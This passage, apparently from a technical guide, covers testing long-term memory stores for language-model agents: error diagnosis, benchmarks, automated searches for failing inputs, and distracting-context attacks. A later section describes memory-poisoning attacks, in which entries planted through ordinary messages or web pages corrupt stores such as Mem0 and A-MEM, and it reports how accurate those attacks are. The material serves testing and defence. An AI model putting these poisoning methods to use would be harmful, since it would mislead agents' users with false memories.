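4. Did the answering model use it correctly? If not, it is a reasoning error.

In one recorded case, an invented character called Thorne starts building miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The model must determine whether he will start one now, when his motivation is 5. The right answer is no. The search returned one entry about Thorne building automatons and another about the motivation chart on his workshop wall. The model answered that he probably wouldn't start a new one but might tinker. The case passes the storage check because the habit is in the store, but it fails the summary check because the threshold of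 8 is missing, and the diagnosis ends there. A judge that read only the answer might have accepted "probably not" and missed the damaged entry.

A correct answer can also hide a failed search. One model received a memory about fortune cookies when asked what colour blood would be in air, but still answered "bright red" from what it had learned in training.

Because the checks stop at the first failure, the counts don't show how many answers each repair would fix. Suppose that summaries damage 40 of 100 needed facts, and that the search independently misses 30% of entries. The judge will report 40 summary errors. The search misses 18 of the 60 intact facts, so the judge also reports 18 retrieval errors, and 42 facts reach the model. If an engineer fixes every summary, the search will miss 30 of the 100 facts, and 70 will reach the model. Reported retrieval errors rise from 18 to 30 even though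 the search is no worse.

Storage and summary errors are also harder to tell apart than the checks suggest. In one case, Captain Aurelio recites a proverb only when someone offers him black tea, and the store kept the ritual but lost the exclusive condition. In another, Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill, and the store kept the habit and the place but lost the "only". Garg and colleagues call the first a summary error and the second a storage error, though they look like the same fault.

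Some of the questions have a logical flaw. Marek gives his carved coin only to people he has known for at least seven years. A friend of eight years asks whether he will get one, and the expected answer is yes. But the rule doesn't guarantee a coin to everyone Marek has known that long. The model's answer, "Probably — but not guaranteed", is a fair reading, yet the researchers counted it as a reasoning error. Questions whose condition is not met, like the one about Thorne, don't have this problem. Testers can avoid the flaw by using "whenever" for rules that should produce a yes and "only when" for rules that should produce a no.

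Garg and colleagues compared the judge with human grading on 100 examples. The judge matched the human grading on 98% of the answers and 98.4% of the error types. The examples produced 364 error labels because a question can require several memories. None of the labels was a reasoning error, so the comparison doesn't test how well the judge recognises reasoning errors.

### What the four stores got wrong

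Garg and colleagues tested four open-source memory stores. Mem0 extracts short facts and lets a language model add, update or delete them. A-MEM writes longer descriptive notes and links them. SimpleMem keeps a compressed list of conversation turns, and StructMem builds a graph of people, things and relations. For comparison, they added Verbatim-RAG. It saves every conversation word for word, so it cannot make a storage or summary error, and it searches the saved text by similarity.

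No store did best on every dataset. StructMem did well on most datasets but very badly on Coexisting-Facts, and Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Garg and colleagues plot the accuracies with 95% intervals, which are about 19 points wide for a dataset of 100 questions when accuracy is near 50%, so small gaps between stores are weak evidence that one is better.

The errors didn't always occur at the stage a dataset was meant to test, so a tester who knew only the dataset's design could blame the wrong stage. Persona-Retrieval was meant to expose storage errors, but three of the four stores failed on it because they shortened the essays too much. Only Mem0 failed at storage. Its language model has to issue a separate command for each fact it saves, and it issued too few for a long essay. On the one-sentence entries of Coexisting-Facts, Mem0 saved everything accurately.

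Returning more entries per question helped on Coexisting-Facts but did little where summaries had dropped a condition, since search cannot recover what is no longer in the store. It did some harm on Persona-Retrieval's questions about the wrong person, where the model sometimes said that it didn't remember the person and then answered from somebody else's habits.

Using a stronger language model inside the store rarely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. Garg and colleagues suggest that more capable models write longer entries, which clutter the prompt. On Coexisting-Facts, longer entries also made the search worse, because an entry that covers several subjects is less similar to a question about any one of them. But on the hard conditional facts and the persona essays, accuracy was generally higher when entries were longer, because they kept more detail.

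Verbatim-RAG often beat at least one of the four stores but almost never all of them. It did best on Conditional-Facts, where most errors came from summaries, and worst on Coexisting-Facts and Long-Hop, where most came from retrieval. Garg and colleagues conclude that keeping the original text removes summary errors but worsens retrieval, because nothing links or standardises scattered facts. The order of the checks alone would cause some increase in retrieval errors, as in the invented example, but this effect should be small on Coexisting-Facts and Long-Hop, where each fact is already a single sentence and a summary has little to remove.

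They also conclude that architecture, not the intelligence of the model, limits current stores. The results support this for the models they put inside the stores, but "architecture" may be too broad a term. *When Does Memory Help?* rebuilt the same kinds of store with different components and found large differences in performance. One store kept a running summary. When it shortened old text by cutting it off, agents completed 0% to 15% of tasks involving changed facts, depending on the type of work. When a language model wrote the summary, they completed 70% to 100%. But a language model made a store of separate facts worse. Agents using that store completed 100% of one group of IT tasks when hand-written patterns extracted the facts, and 40% when a language model did.

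### Supplying all the evidence

A full-evidence condition, which places every needed fact in the prompt, can also separate a store's faults from the model's, because any remaining errors cannot be retrieval errors. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* used such a version of LongMemEval, covering the 306 questions that draw on several sessions, on dates or on updated facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still got 36 of them wrong, or about 12%.

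Judge models from two developers agreed that 16 of the 36 failures were state drift, the paper's term for a model acting on an old or incomplete version of a fact even though the current version is in the prompt. Nine others were correct answers in the wrong format, and in one the model had the right value but reasoned about it incorrectly. With so few failures, the share of state drift could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Human annotators also assigned fewer failures to this category than the judges did, so 16 is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

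Drift was more common among failures on questions that combine several sessions (10 of 14) than among failures on questions about a single updated fact (2 of 8). The paper treats this as a sign that the problem grows when a decision depends on several sources. The difference is consistent with that, but an exact test gives $p = 0.07$.

A control that gives the same model the full evidence sets a rough limit on how much a better store can reduce errors, which helps engineers decide what to work on. If the model gets 30% of the questions wrong with the store and 12% wrong with the full evidence, about 18 percentage points of the error come from the store. A better store could exceed this limit by removing stale values that the original conversations contain.

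The paper's own benchmark, StateMemBench, does this without a judge to explain each error. Each of its 234 scenarios begins as a small program that sets rules, changes values and grants exceptions. Running the program gives the right answer. The researchers also run a set of lazy strategies on it, such as repeating the most frequently mentioned value or leaving a total unchanged after one of its inputs has changed. They use the scenario if at least one lazy strategy gives a different answer from the program. When a system later gives that wrong answer, the answer indicates which mistake the system made. In some scenarios the old answer remains correct, which catches systems that discard earlier decisions too readily.

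With the whole conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 14.9%. Most of the scenarios are about 3,000 tokens long, so length cannot explain the low score. StateMem, which records which facts depend on which others, raised it to 36.3%. The researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning in these runs. They argue that reasoning would not have helped, because the model answered 42 of 50 LongMemEval questions correctly without it and 38 with it. That difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$), and 50 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

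### Facts that change between sessions

*When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, a benchmark that tests whether agents act on the latest version of a fact. The agents use tools to do customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical sequence, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, and the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the customer revises the amount. In another, the customer asks for the refund without stating the amount, and a program checks whether the agent entered the latest one.

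Such a test works only if the agent cannot find the amount anywhere else. Before each run, a leak check confirms that the amount appears in neither the inputs to the final session nor the initial database. In early trials, some agents issued the refund during the first session, so the database was already correct before the final session began. MERIT therefore counts a success only if the database becomes correct during the final session.

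Searching a question for the exact stored value would miss subtler hints. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), another benchmark for agents with tools, excludes any question whose missing values a competent agent could infer from the request itself. A customer who says that her account number "ends in 9920" gives away part of it. A user who asks for somewhere that serves pasta and pizza has in effect asked for Italian food, even if the word "Italian" appears only in the memory store.

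Running the agent without memory is a good check for every kind of leak. In MERIT's pilot, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions. They completed 83% to 100% of the other tasks, so they were able to use the tools.

The clearest differences between stores appeared on revised facts. These are the success rates for a store that saves past sessions and retrieves passages similar to the request:

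| Type of work | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| IT operations | 95% | 45% | 38% |
| Personal assistance | 30% | 60% | 37% |

The lowest and highest figures, 30% and 95%, come from the same model. Most of the scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 tasks behind each. With so few tasks, a gap like the one between 70% and 90% may be chance, but the gap between 30% and 95% is far too large to be. Scores also varied between runs with different random seeds. In customer support, GPT-4.1-mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% in three such runs, so an evaluator who ran the test once could have reported any of these.

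Retrieval by similarity fails here because the old and new refund amounts look equally relevant, so the store returns both without showing which is newer. A language model that rewrites a summary after every session usually keeps only the latest amount, and agents with such a summary succeeded on 80% to 100% of the same tasks. Agents with a store that overwrites individual facts succeeded on 70% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only on customer support, showed the same pattern, succeeding on 75% of tasks with retrieval and 100% with either of the other two methods.

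In the pilot, the fact store overwrote old values when facts changed. Agents that received both these facts and retrieved passages did worse on revised facts than agents that received the facts alone, in all three types of work. The passages brought back the old values that the fact store had removed. When the researchers planted stale records at a rate of 30%, the combined store lost 25 points, the only statistically significant loss in that experiment.

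### Retrieved values that agents did not use

In 55 of MERIT's pilot tasks with revised facts, the similarity search returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 (55%). This count comes from a string search for the value in the agent's tool commands, which could miss an address written in a different format.

*When Does Memory Help?* checked the string search against one human annotator on 100 episodes. The two agreed on 93, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In all seven disagreements, the annotator found that the agent had used the value and the search had missed it. These figures fit a sample in which the search marked about 14 episodes as "ignored" and was wrong about half of them. They would also fit one in which agents almost always ignored the value, but the other results make that unlikely. If half of the 25 "ignored" values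 in the pilot were also false alarms, agents used the right value about three quarters of the time. Agents would still sometimes fail to use what they retrieve, but the 55% figure for how often they use it is probably too low.

The result seems to conflict with MemFail, where reasoning errors were rare. The findings probably differ because MERIT's similarity search often gives the model an old and a new value of the same fact together, which MemFail never does.

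This also makes it harder to say which stage is at fault. Under MemFail's checks, an agent that receives both refund amounts and chooses the old one has made a reasoning error, because it had the right entry. But the same models rarely make this mistake when the store has deleted the old amount. The error occurs in the model, but the easiest fix may be to change the storage step, or to add dates to the entries so the model can tell which is newer.

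An agent can also remember a value but have a reason not to use it. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the full record of earlier sessions, it completed only 75% of the refund tasks, compared with 100% for the three models in the main experiment. In the transcripts, it quoted the right amount but declined to pay, noting that the revised figure rested only on the customer's word and asking for a supervisor's approval. A company might well want this behaviour, but without the full-record control, a tester could have mistaken it for forgetting.

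String matching can detect when an agent uses a remembered refund amount or room number, but many memories influence an agent without appearing in its output. A note that a user hates early meetings might lead the agent to propose 2 p.m. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) has a judge model compare each delivered memory with what the agent already knew, then decide whether and how the agent used the memory. A program checks that every verdict cites steps in the agent's record that the judge read in full. This makes the verdicts traceable, though the judge can still misinterpret the steps it cites.

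### Failures that take time to appear

A store can pass every test in its first week and fail months later, even if nobody has changed the model. Suppose a store rewrites its summary after every session, with a 98% chance of keeping any particular detail each time. The chance that the detail is still there falls to 82% after 10 sessions and 36% after 50. A tester who checks only the first few rewrites would see almost no errors.

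*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) calls this kind of decline "ageing" and introduces AgingBench to measure it. The benchmark generates long timelines and divides ageing into four mechanisms: compression, interference, revision and maintenance. It reruns cases under changed conditions to identify which stage of the store is probably responsible. The paper reports that an agent's replies can remain well formed while its memory deteriorates, so users may not notice. The decline is sharp for derived state, meaning values the agent must work out from other facts.

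A derived value can become wrong when a fact it depends on changes. For example, if a user has allocated £900 of a £1,200 budget and then cancels a £200 booking, the store must update the booking, the total spent and the amount left. An entry saying "£300 left" was correct when the agent wrote it, and nothing in the entry shows that it is now wrong. StateMemBench includes the same fault among its lazy strategies. To test for it, the evaluator should ask for both the changed fact and the derived value, since a store may update only one of them.

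Asking the same questions at several dates, as Spencer did at weeks three, six and nine, shows when accuracy begins to fall. But facts get older as the store gets larger, and either change could cause the decline. To separate the two, the evaluator can also ask about a fact from the previous day at each date. If accuracy on these recent facts falls too, the size of the store is a likely cause. If accuracy falls only on the older facts, repeated rewriting or deletion is more likely.

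Reversals are another useful case for a long timeline. For example, an agent might send invoices to the Leeds office for 20 sessions before the company moves the work to York. A store that only adds entries then has 20 records of the old rule and one of the new. The evaluator should include a run without memory in which the agent can look up the current rule in a company handbook. If the agent does better without the store, the stored memories are hurting its performance. MERIT's memory-dependent tasks cannot detect this harm because agents without memory almost always fail them, so no store can do noticeably worse.

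### Assigning faults with a judge model

*EvalMem* looks for faults at every stage instead of stopping at the first. The system under test runs normally on a conversation and a question. The evaluation then uses the right answer, the passages that support it and a list of key facts from those passages, none of which the system received. Three examiners inspect the store, the context that reached the model and the answer, so they can find several defects behind one wrong answer. In the invented example of damaged summaries and missed entries, this approach could show that some entries had both problems, and an engineer would know that fixing the summaries was not enough.

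A missing entry is a fault only when the conversation contains the answer to the question. Otherwise, the system should have nothing to retrieve, and a confident answer is the fault. *EvalMem* also needs access to the contents of the store and the exact context that the model received, so testers can't use it on a commercial assistant that shows only its replies. They can still run a full-evidence control on such a product by pasting the relevant facts into a new conversation with memory turned off.

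A judge's reliability depends on what it has to decide. The 98.4% accuracy that Garg and colleagues report comes from narrow questions, such as whether the store contains a particular preference, where the judge only has to compare the original fact with the full store. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, the judges had to work out why a model had gone wrong even though all the evidence was present. Two passes agreed on whether a LongMemEval failure was state drift with a kappa of 0.67, but the kappa with a judge from another model family was only 0.37. If each judge labels about half of the failures as drift, these values correspond to agreement on about 84% and 69% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on which mechanism had caused the drift was close to chance.

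A judge's explanation of a failure is best treated as a hypothesis, which the tester can check by changing one part of the system and running the case again. Suppose an assistant gives a user's old address. The tester can start by putting the current address in the prompt, with no other entries. If the answer is still wrong, the store is not the only problem. If the answer is now right, the tester can replace the address with the relevant entry exactly as the store saved it. A wrong answer then suggests that the entry is damaged or stale, while a right one suggests that the search either missed the entry or returned the old address with it. To tell which, the tester can add the old address back to the prompt. The tester needs to run each version several times before attributing a change in the answer to the repair.

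## Searching automatically for failing inputs

Hand-written edge cases expose only the failures a tester has thought of. A program can try far more combinations of delay, decoys and wording, and use the result of each test to choose the next one.

### The search loop

An automatic search repeats six steps:

1. Start from a valid case, such as a conversation and a question that the system answers correctly.
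2. Change the case in a way that still leaves one right answer.
3. Run the system on the changed case.
4. Check the answer.
5. Score how close the system came to failing.
6. Use the scores to choose which case to change next, and how.

The score matters because a checker that returns only right or wrong gives every case the same result until the first failure. One remedy is to run the system $n$ times on the same case and use the share of right answers as the score. Suppose an assistant gives a user's address correctly in 10 of 10 runs after five sessions and in 7 of 10 after fifty. Longer delays are then worth testing, although a single run would probably have passed in both cases. This method requires $n$ runs per case instead of one.

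Random sampling leaves out the last two steps and draws each case independently from some distribution $Q$. If a share $p$ of the cases fail, finding the first failure takes $1/p$ tests on average, or 50 tests if 2% fail and 1,000 if 0.1% fail. Random sampling needs no score, the tests can all run at once, and the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under $Q$. A guided search doesn't provide that estimate because it concentrates its tests where the system fails.

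A tree search treats the starting case as a root and each changed version as a branch. It extends the branches where earlier changes led to failures or near failures, so it suits failures that take several changes to produce. An evolutionary search keeps a group of cases, selects those that came closest to failing, combines features from pairs of them and adds random alterations. It works best when two features that each cause a little trouble cause much more together. Both methods need a score for every case, and each round must wait for the previous round's results. They can also spend most of the budget on minor variations of the first failure they find.

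### Broad and local search in ProbeLLM

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProbeLLM, a program that uses a tree search to find many kinds of failure in one language model. It tests general knowledge, reasoning and coding, not memory. The program starts from questions in an existing benchmark. A generator model, GPT-5.2 in most runs, writes new questions and uses Python and web search to work out reference answers. A judge model then compares the target model's replies with these answers.

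The program alternates between broad and local search. For a broad step, it groups the existing questions by topic, shows the generator one question from each group and asks for a question on a different topic. For a local step, the generator alters a detail of one question, such as a name, to see whether the failure recurs. To decide which question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate $c$ the value

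$$\hat p(c)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_c}}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of tests that grew out of $c$, $\hat p(c)$ is the share of them that the target failed, and $N$ is the number of tests that grew out of $c$'s parent. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours candidates that it has seldom tried. With $\beta=1$ and $N=10$, a candidate with 6 failures in 8 tests gets $0.75+0.54=1.29$. One with a single failure in 2 tests gets $0.50+1.07=1.57$, so the program tries that one next. The same rule chooses between a broad and a local step.

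The limit was 100 tests for each of five benchmarks, or 500 per target model. The 12 target models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B got an average of 80% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 50% for AutoDetect and 41% for PAIR, two earlier automated methods. This comparison doesn't show how much the tree contributed, because neither earlier method is ProbeLLM's question generator without the tree. Questions deeper in the tree had higher error rates on four of the five benchmarks, which suggests that building on past failures helped. Each question cost less than $0.10 on average, so a full run of 500 cost less than $50.

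ProbeLLM then groups the failure cases into failure modes. A language model first describes each error, and the program groups the cases by both question and error description, because grouping by question alone would mostly separate topics. For each group, a language model reads a few typical failures and some from the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The pairs help it describe the limits of the failure. For a memory system, a description such as "gets addresses wrong" would be too broad if the system gets addresses right when they have changed only once.

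Between 32% and 51% of ProbeLLM's failure cases fitted no group, depending on the target model, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. The failures ProbeLLM found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet formed 11 groups, while the model's failures on the original benchmarks formed 2. Models with higher error rates also tended to have more groups, with a correlation of 0.86. Huang, Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models fail in more ways, but clustering usually produces more groups when there are more cases.

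### Tree search for distracting context

In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to memory by searching for text that makes a model answer a question wrongly without changing the right answer. Their method, now called Adaptive Distraction, starts from a multiple-choice question. For each wrong option, a language model adds text to the question that is meant to make that option more tempting. A filter discards versions that change the question's meaning or make it more than ten times as long.

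The target model answers each remaining version five times. If all five answers are wrong, the version goes on the list of finds. Otherwise, it gets the priority

$$V=\frac{e^{2/r}}{\text{depth}}$$

where $r$ is the share of right answers and the depth is the version's level in the tree. At the same depth, a version with one right answer in five has about 150 times the priority of a version with two. The search therefore almost always extends the version that came closest to failing. Unlike ProbeLLM, it gives no bonus to neglected branches, since its aim is to find damaging versions of one question and not a wide range of failures.

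Seven models from 2024 averaged 84% on a sample of original questions and 32% on the versions from the search. Making the questions longer without trying to distract the model lowered the average only to 76%, and a single round of distracting additions lowered it to 77%. This comparison exaggerates the search's advantage, because the search kept only versions that the model used in it had already answered incorrectly, including some questions that this model got wrong with no addition. The two simpler methods did not select questions this way.

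Choosing the most promising version seems to have contributed little. With the full priority formula, the search found a failing version for 59% of questions, compared with 53% without $r$. Most of the effect probably came from trying many versions and keeping the ones that failed, as Jia and Liang did when they kept the most damaging of five sentences.

Each failing input cost $0.0082 to find. A classifier that skipped questions unlikely to yield a failure raised the success rate from 59% to 82% and lowered the cost to $0.0064. The classifier saves money by skipping the questions on which a failure would be most surprising, so a tester who wants to know how a system can fail should not rely on it alone.

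Instructions to focus on the essential part of the question changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. Retraining did much more. Huang, Wang and colleagues collected about 1,200 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, used most of them to retrain three small open models and kept the rest for testing:

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |
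| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |

GPT-4o, without retraining, scored 56.8% on the same test. The training and test sets shared no original questions, but all the distracting text came from the same search, so the models may have learned to resist only this style of distraction. In ProbeLLM's retraining experiment, scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, and the gains on error-prone questions levelled off after 150 to 200 training examples.

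### Evolutionary search over features

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each test input as a list of features and searches over the lists. It tests language models for unsafe replies and two in-car assistants, one of them an industrial system from BMW, for poor recommendations. A request to an in-car assistant has 13 features, including the type of venue, the minimum rating, the politeness of the request and the number of filler words. These allow more than 11 million combinations, and a run of about 1,000 tests covers less than 0.01% of them.

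STELLAR keeps a population of 20 lists, each describing a request. It might take a polite request for an Italian restaurant and a slangy request for a bar, swap their styles and add a word that speech recognition has misheard. A language model turns the new list into a sentence. The score combines a judge model's grade of the reply with a direct comparison, independent of the judge, between the venue the driver asked for and the one the assistant found.

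Runs lasted two hours for safety and three for navigation. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times, and at most 4.3 times, as many failures as the baselines. The baselines were random sampling, a method that covers combinations of four features at a time and, for safety only, an earlier tool called ASTRAL. GPT-5-Chat failed least often, in 27% of STELLAR's safety tests and 24% of its navigation tests.

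Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar ones and counted how many groups each method found. In the safety tests, random sampling found 89% to 92% of the groups on four of the six models, while STELLAR found 79% to 86%. The two were level on GPT-4o, and STELLAR led by two percentage points on GPT-5-Chat. STELLAR also led on both in-car assistants when they ran on GPT-5-Chat. A tester looking for different kinds of failure should therefore use random sampling for some of the tests, at least until failures become rare.

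The judge that graded the replies, GPT-4o-mini, matched human labels imperfectly, with F1 scores of 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation (1 is perfect agreement). A search that tries to lower the judge's grade will also find good replies that the judge marks down, so some of the extra failures may be judging errors. Still, an expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems reviewed nine types of failure found in the BMW assistant and considered all of them realistic. He had not seen two of them in earlier testing. In one of the two, a distorted word led the assistant to misread the name of a venue.

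### A search aimed at memory

None of these three searches tests whether a system remembers facts from one session to the next, and Sorokin and colleagues leave conversations with several turns to future work. They describe MORTAR, a framework that deletes, repeats or shuffles the turns of a dialogue and checks how the replies change. This is metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks a relation between two answers without needing to know either in advance. For example, adding a conversation about gardening to a memory store should not change the system's answer when asked for the user's address. Such a test misses any error that the system makes both before and after the change.

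A program that tracks the true state can catch those errors too. Suppose it simulates a user who has a parking bay at work. The user can state a fact ("My bay is number 14"), update it ("They've moved me to 41") or retract it ("I've given up my bay"). After each event, the program changes its own record, so it always has the right answer, even if it's "none". The program uses templates to turn the events into messages, and someone checks beforehand that each template has only one meaning.

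The search varies three properties. Delay is the number of sessions between the last event and the question. Decoys are messages about colleagues' parking bays. The wording of the retraction is either direct or indirect, as in "Tom has taken over my bay now that I cycle." The question is always whether the user has a bay and, if so, which one. With ten runs per case, an invented search might produce these results:

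| Delay (sessions) | Decoys | Retraction | Right answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | direct | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | direct | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | direct | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | indirect | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | indirect | 3 |
| 50 | 4 | indirect | 2 |

A sweep that changed one property at a time would stop after the fourth row, having found no score below 8 out of 10. An evolutionary search could reach the fifth row by combining the third and fourth rows, and a tree search could reach it by adding decoys to the fourth. The last two rows differ by only one answer, which is too small a difference to attribute to the delay.

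If the tester can see which entries the store retrieves, the rank of the needed entry is a finer score than the share of right answers. For example, if a store returns five entries and the needed one is fifth, one more decoy ranked above it would push it out of the results, even if every answer so far has been right. Measuring the rank also takes only one retrieval and no call to the answering model.

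Searching for inputs that make a memory store fail takes more computation than searching for hard questions, because each test may require running a whole history. A thousand cases with 50 sessions each, run ten times, come to 500,000 sessions. The tester can avoid much of this by saving a copy of the store after the part of the history that several cases share, then continuing each case from that copy. But if the store garbled a fact in the shared part, every case built on the copy will contain the error. The tester should therefore replay a failing case's history from the beginning before accepting the result.

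### Confirming and shortening a find

The first check on a failing case is to run it again, because a search picks out unlucky runs as well as real weaknesses. A case that fails 30% of the time has about a 1 in 400 chance of failing five times in a row, so a search through 1,000 such cases would list two or three as failing every time. This effect appears in Adaptive Distraction, where each model's list was meant to hold only questions that the model had got wrong five times out of five. GPT-4o-mini later answered 18.5% of the questions on its list correctly. The reported failure rate should come only from the new runs.

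The next check is whether the question has one right answer and the answer key gives it. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct, which is a good rate for generated questions. But a model that answers correctly fails the test when the reference is wrong, so faulty questions are more common among the reported failures than among all the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of ProbeLLM's questions on average in one comparison of models. If 6.4% of those questions had wrong reference answers, they could account for more than a fifth of the failures. As models improve, they make fewer real errors while the number of faulty questions stays the same, so a larger share of the reported failures is false. Generating the answers with a program that keeps track of the true state removes most of this problem, though a badly worded template can still make a question ambiguous.

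People should also try to solve the case without seeing the reference answer, because agreeing that an answer still holds is easier than finding it. Huang, Wang and colleagues instead had students compare 800 altered questions with the originals. The students judged that the right answer had stayed the same for 91% to 99% of the questions, depending on the dataset. However, one altered question asks how drinking coffee affects growth, after a sentence about studies which suggest that too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and growth. The reference answer is that coffee has no effect. The added sentence is evidence for a different answer, so a person who trusted it would fail as well.

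Reading 50 sessions to check one parking bay takes too long, so it helps to shorten the case first. Software testers call the usual method delta debugging. The program removes half of the sessions, works out the true answer again and reruns the system several times. If the system still fails about as often, the program keeps the shorter version. If not, it puts the sessions back and tries removing the other half, then quarters, and so on down to single messages. In the parking example, this might leave the original message about bay 14, the remark that Tom has taken it over, and two messages about colleagues' bays.

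Removing sessions also shortens the history, which could itself fix the failure. When a removal restores the right answer, the tester can replace the removed text with neutral small talk of the same length. If the system fails again, the length was responsible, not the content. Once nothing more can be removed without fixing the failure, the tester can change each remaining part in turn to see what it contributes. If replacing the remark about Tom with "I've given up my bay" restores the right answer, the indirect wording is part of the cause. The tester can then use the substitutions described earlier to trace the error to a stage of the store.

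### Attackers as searchers

An attacker can run the same loop with less access and their own goal, such as making the system answer one particular question wrongly. They may be unable to see the store or what it retrieves. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on what a store saves according to the attacker's access. Some attackers can alter the collection of documents that an agent searches, some can only talk to the agent, and others control only something the agent may come across, such as a web page.

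Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ER-MIA*, tested an attacker who can only send ordinary messages that the system may save. They planted entries in the stores A-MEM and Mem0 and asked LoCoMo's answerable questions, using three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. In one setting, the attacker knows the earlier conversations but not the future questions, and plants entries that resemble existing memories. In the other, the attacker knows the questions but not the conversations. The table gives the fall in F1 relative to the same store without planted entries, as a range over the models and, in the first row, over the types of entry:

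| Planted entries | A-MEM | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Resembling existing memories, one type at a time | 2–27% | 38–74% |
| One for each question | 40–48% | 44–52% |
| Two for each question | 47–62% | 53–57% |

Combining several types in Mem0 lowered F1 by 55% to 88% with the smallest model. Returning 30 entries per question instead of 10 slightly raised Mem0's score when the store was clean, but slightly lowered it under each of the four attacks that Piehl and colleagues tried at both settings. At least one planted entry reached the model for 98% to 100% of questions.

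These effects are large, but the starting point was low. F1 was only 23.6% with the smallest model and a clean Mem0 store. An attacker who knows the earlier conversations and can add to the same store also has more access than most outsiders would. But Piehl and colleagues used a fixed set of entry types, whereas a search would adjust them to the system's replies. An attacker who could observe those replies might do more damage.

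Part of the fall in Mem0's score came from clutter. Scrambled or misspelled text, which was not meant to assert anything false, lowered F1 by 38% to 44% with the smallest model, presumably by displacing useful entries from the search results. A control with the same number of harmless entries would show how much of the remaining damage came from what the planted entries claimed.

Tests that plant false statements through the user's own channel also have a validity problem. If someone else uses the user's account to state falsely that a project has failed, the memory store cannot distinguish this from a real update, and accepting it would be correct in a test of changing facts. A fair test of resistance to planted facts must give the system some sign of who wrote each message, and the system must be able to store that sign.

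### What the survey reports about defences

According to a survey by Lin and colleagues, most existing defences against planted text work within a single session or retrieval, so they do not fully protect a memory store that lasts for months. An agent might summarise a manipulated web page today and act on the summary weeks later, and a check on either session alone would cover only half of the attack. Lin and colleagues also find gaps in how researchers test prevention, containment and recovery together.

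Deleting the planted entry may not undo the damage. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that turn past work into reusable skills and later derive new skills from those. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. A test of recovery should therefore check both the planted entry and any facts or summaries derived from it.

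The survey proposes that stores record where each entry came from, restrict who can write and retrieve entries, and let operators restore an earlier state and verify deletions. Meeting these requirements for a safer design would not by itself show that a store resists attack. Strict filtering can also discard legitimate memories, so a tester should measure how many true facts a defence loses as well as how many attacks it stops.

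The reported success rate of an attack depends on which planted messages are counted. Suppose a store saves 40% of planted messages and the agent later acts on half of the saved ones. The attack succeeds for 20% of all planted messages, but a report that counts only saved messages would give 50%. If a defence halved the share of messages saved, that report would still give 50% and show no benefit.

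### Planted and accidental failures

A store can also acquire a false entry without an attacker. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which a user makes a claim in one session and the agent answers questions in a new one. The saved notes sometimes made the claim sound more certain than the user had, and editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. If a user says she might be allergic to penicillin and the store records that she is, that false entry can mislead the agent in the same way as one an attacker planted.

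To tell the two apart, the tester has to trace the entry back to the message it came from. If the message was accurate but the entry is not, the summary or storage step introduced the error and needs repair. If the message itself was false, the tester needs to find out who sent it and whether that person should have been able to write to this user's store. Without a record of sources, the tester can't determine any of this from the entry alone.

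The two kinds of failure also need different estimates of risk. An evaluator can estimate the rate of an accidental failure from ordinary conversations, and one that occurs once in 100,000 questions may be tolerable. A planted failure has no natural rate, because someone who knows how to cause it can repeat it whenever they have access. The shortened version of a failing case helps to show which kind of risk it represents. If it consists of four everyday messages about parking, any employee might trigger the failure by accident. If it depends on a sentence that no user would write, the failure matters mainly where outsiders can get text into the store.

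## Stating what the results establish

After testing, an evaluator may have a table of benchmark scores, a few failure cases and a log of searches that found no failures. What these results establish depends on how the evaluator chose the inputs as well as how the system responded.

| Claim | Benchmark | Stress test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A scores higher than B on this distribution | Yes | Only on the stress distribution, and only if the tester chose the inputs without regard to either system's errors | Both systems' answers to the same questions, and a lead too large for chance |
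| The system can fail | Yes | Yes | One valid input, a correct answer key and a wrong answer |
| It fails this often in use | Yes, if the questions are a random sample of real requests | Only after reweighting | Failure rates for each kind of input, and the share of use that each kind makes up |
| It fails for this reason | Seldom | Yes, if the tester changes one thing at a time | A change to the suspected cause alone that changes the failure rate |
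| It will not fail | No | No | A proof, or a check of every valid input |

The second claim is the easiest to establish, because a single wrong answer is enough. A benchmark can supply that answer as easily as a stress test can, provided someone checks the question and the answer key. Benchmarks provide weaker evidence about why a system fails, because their questions usually differ from one another in several ways at once.

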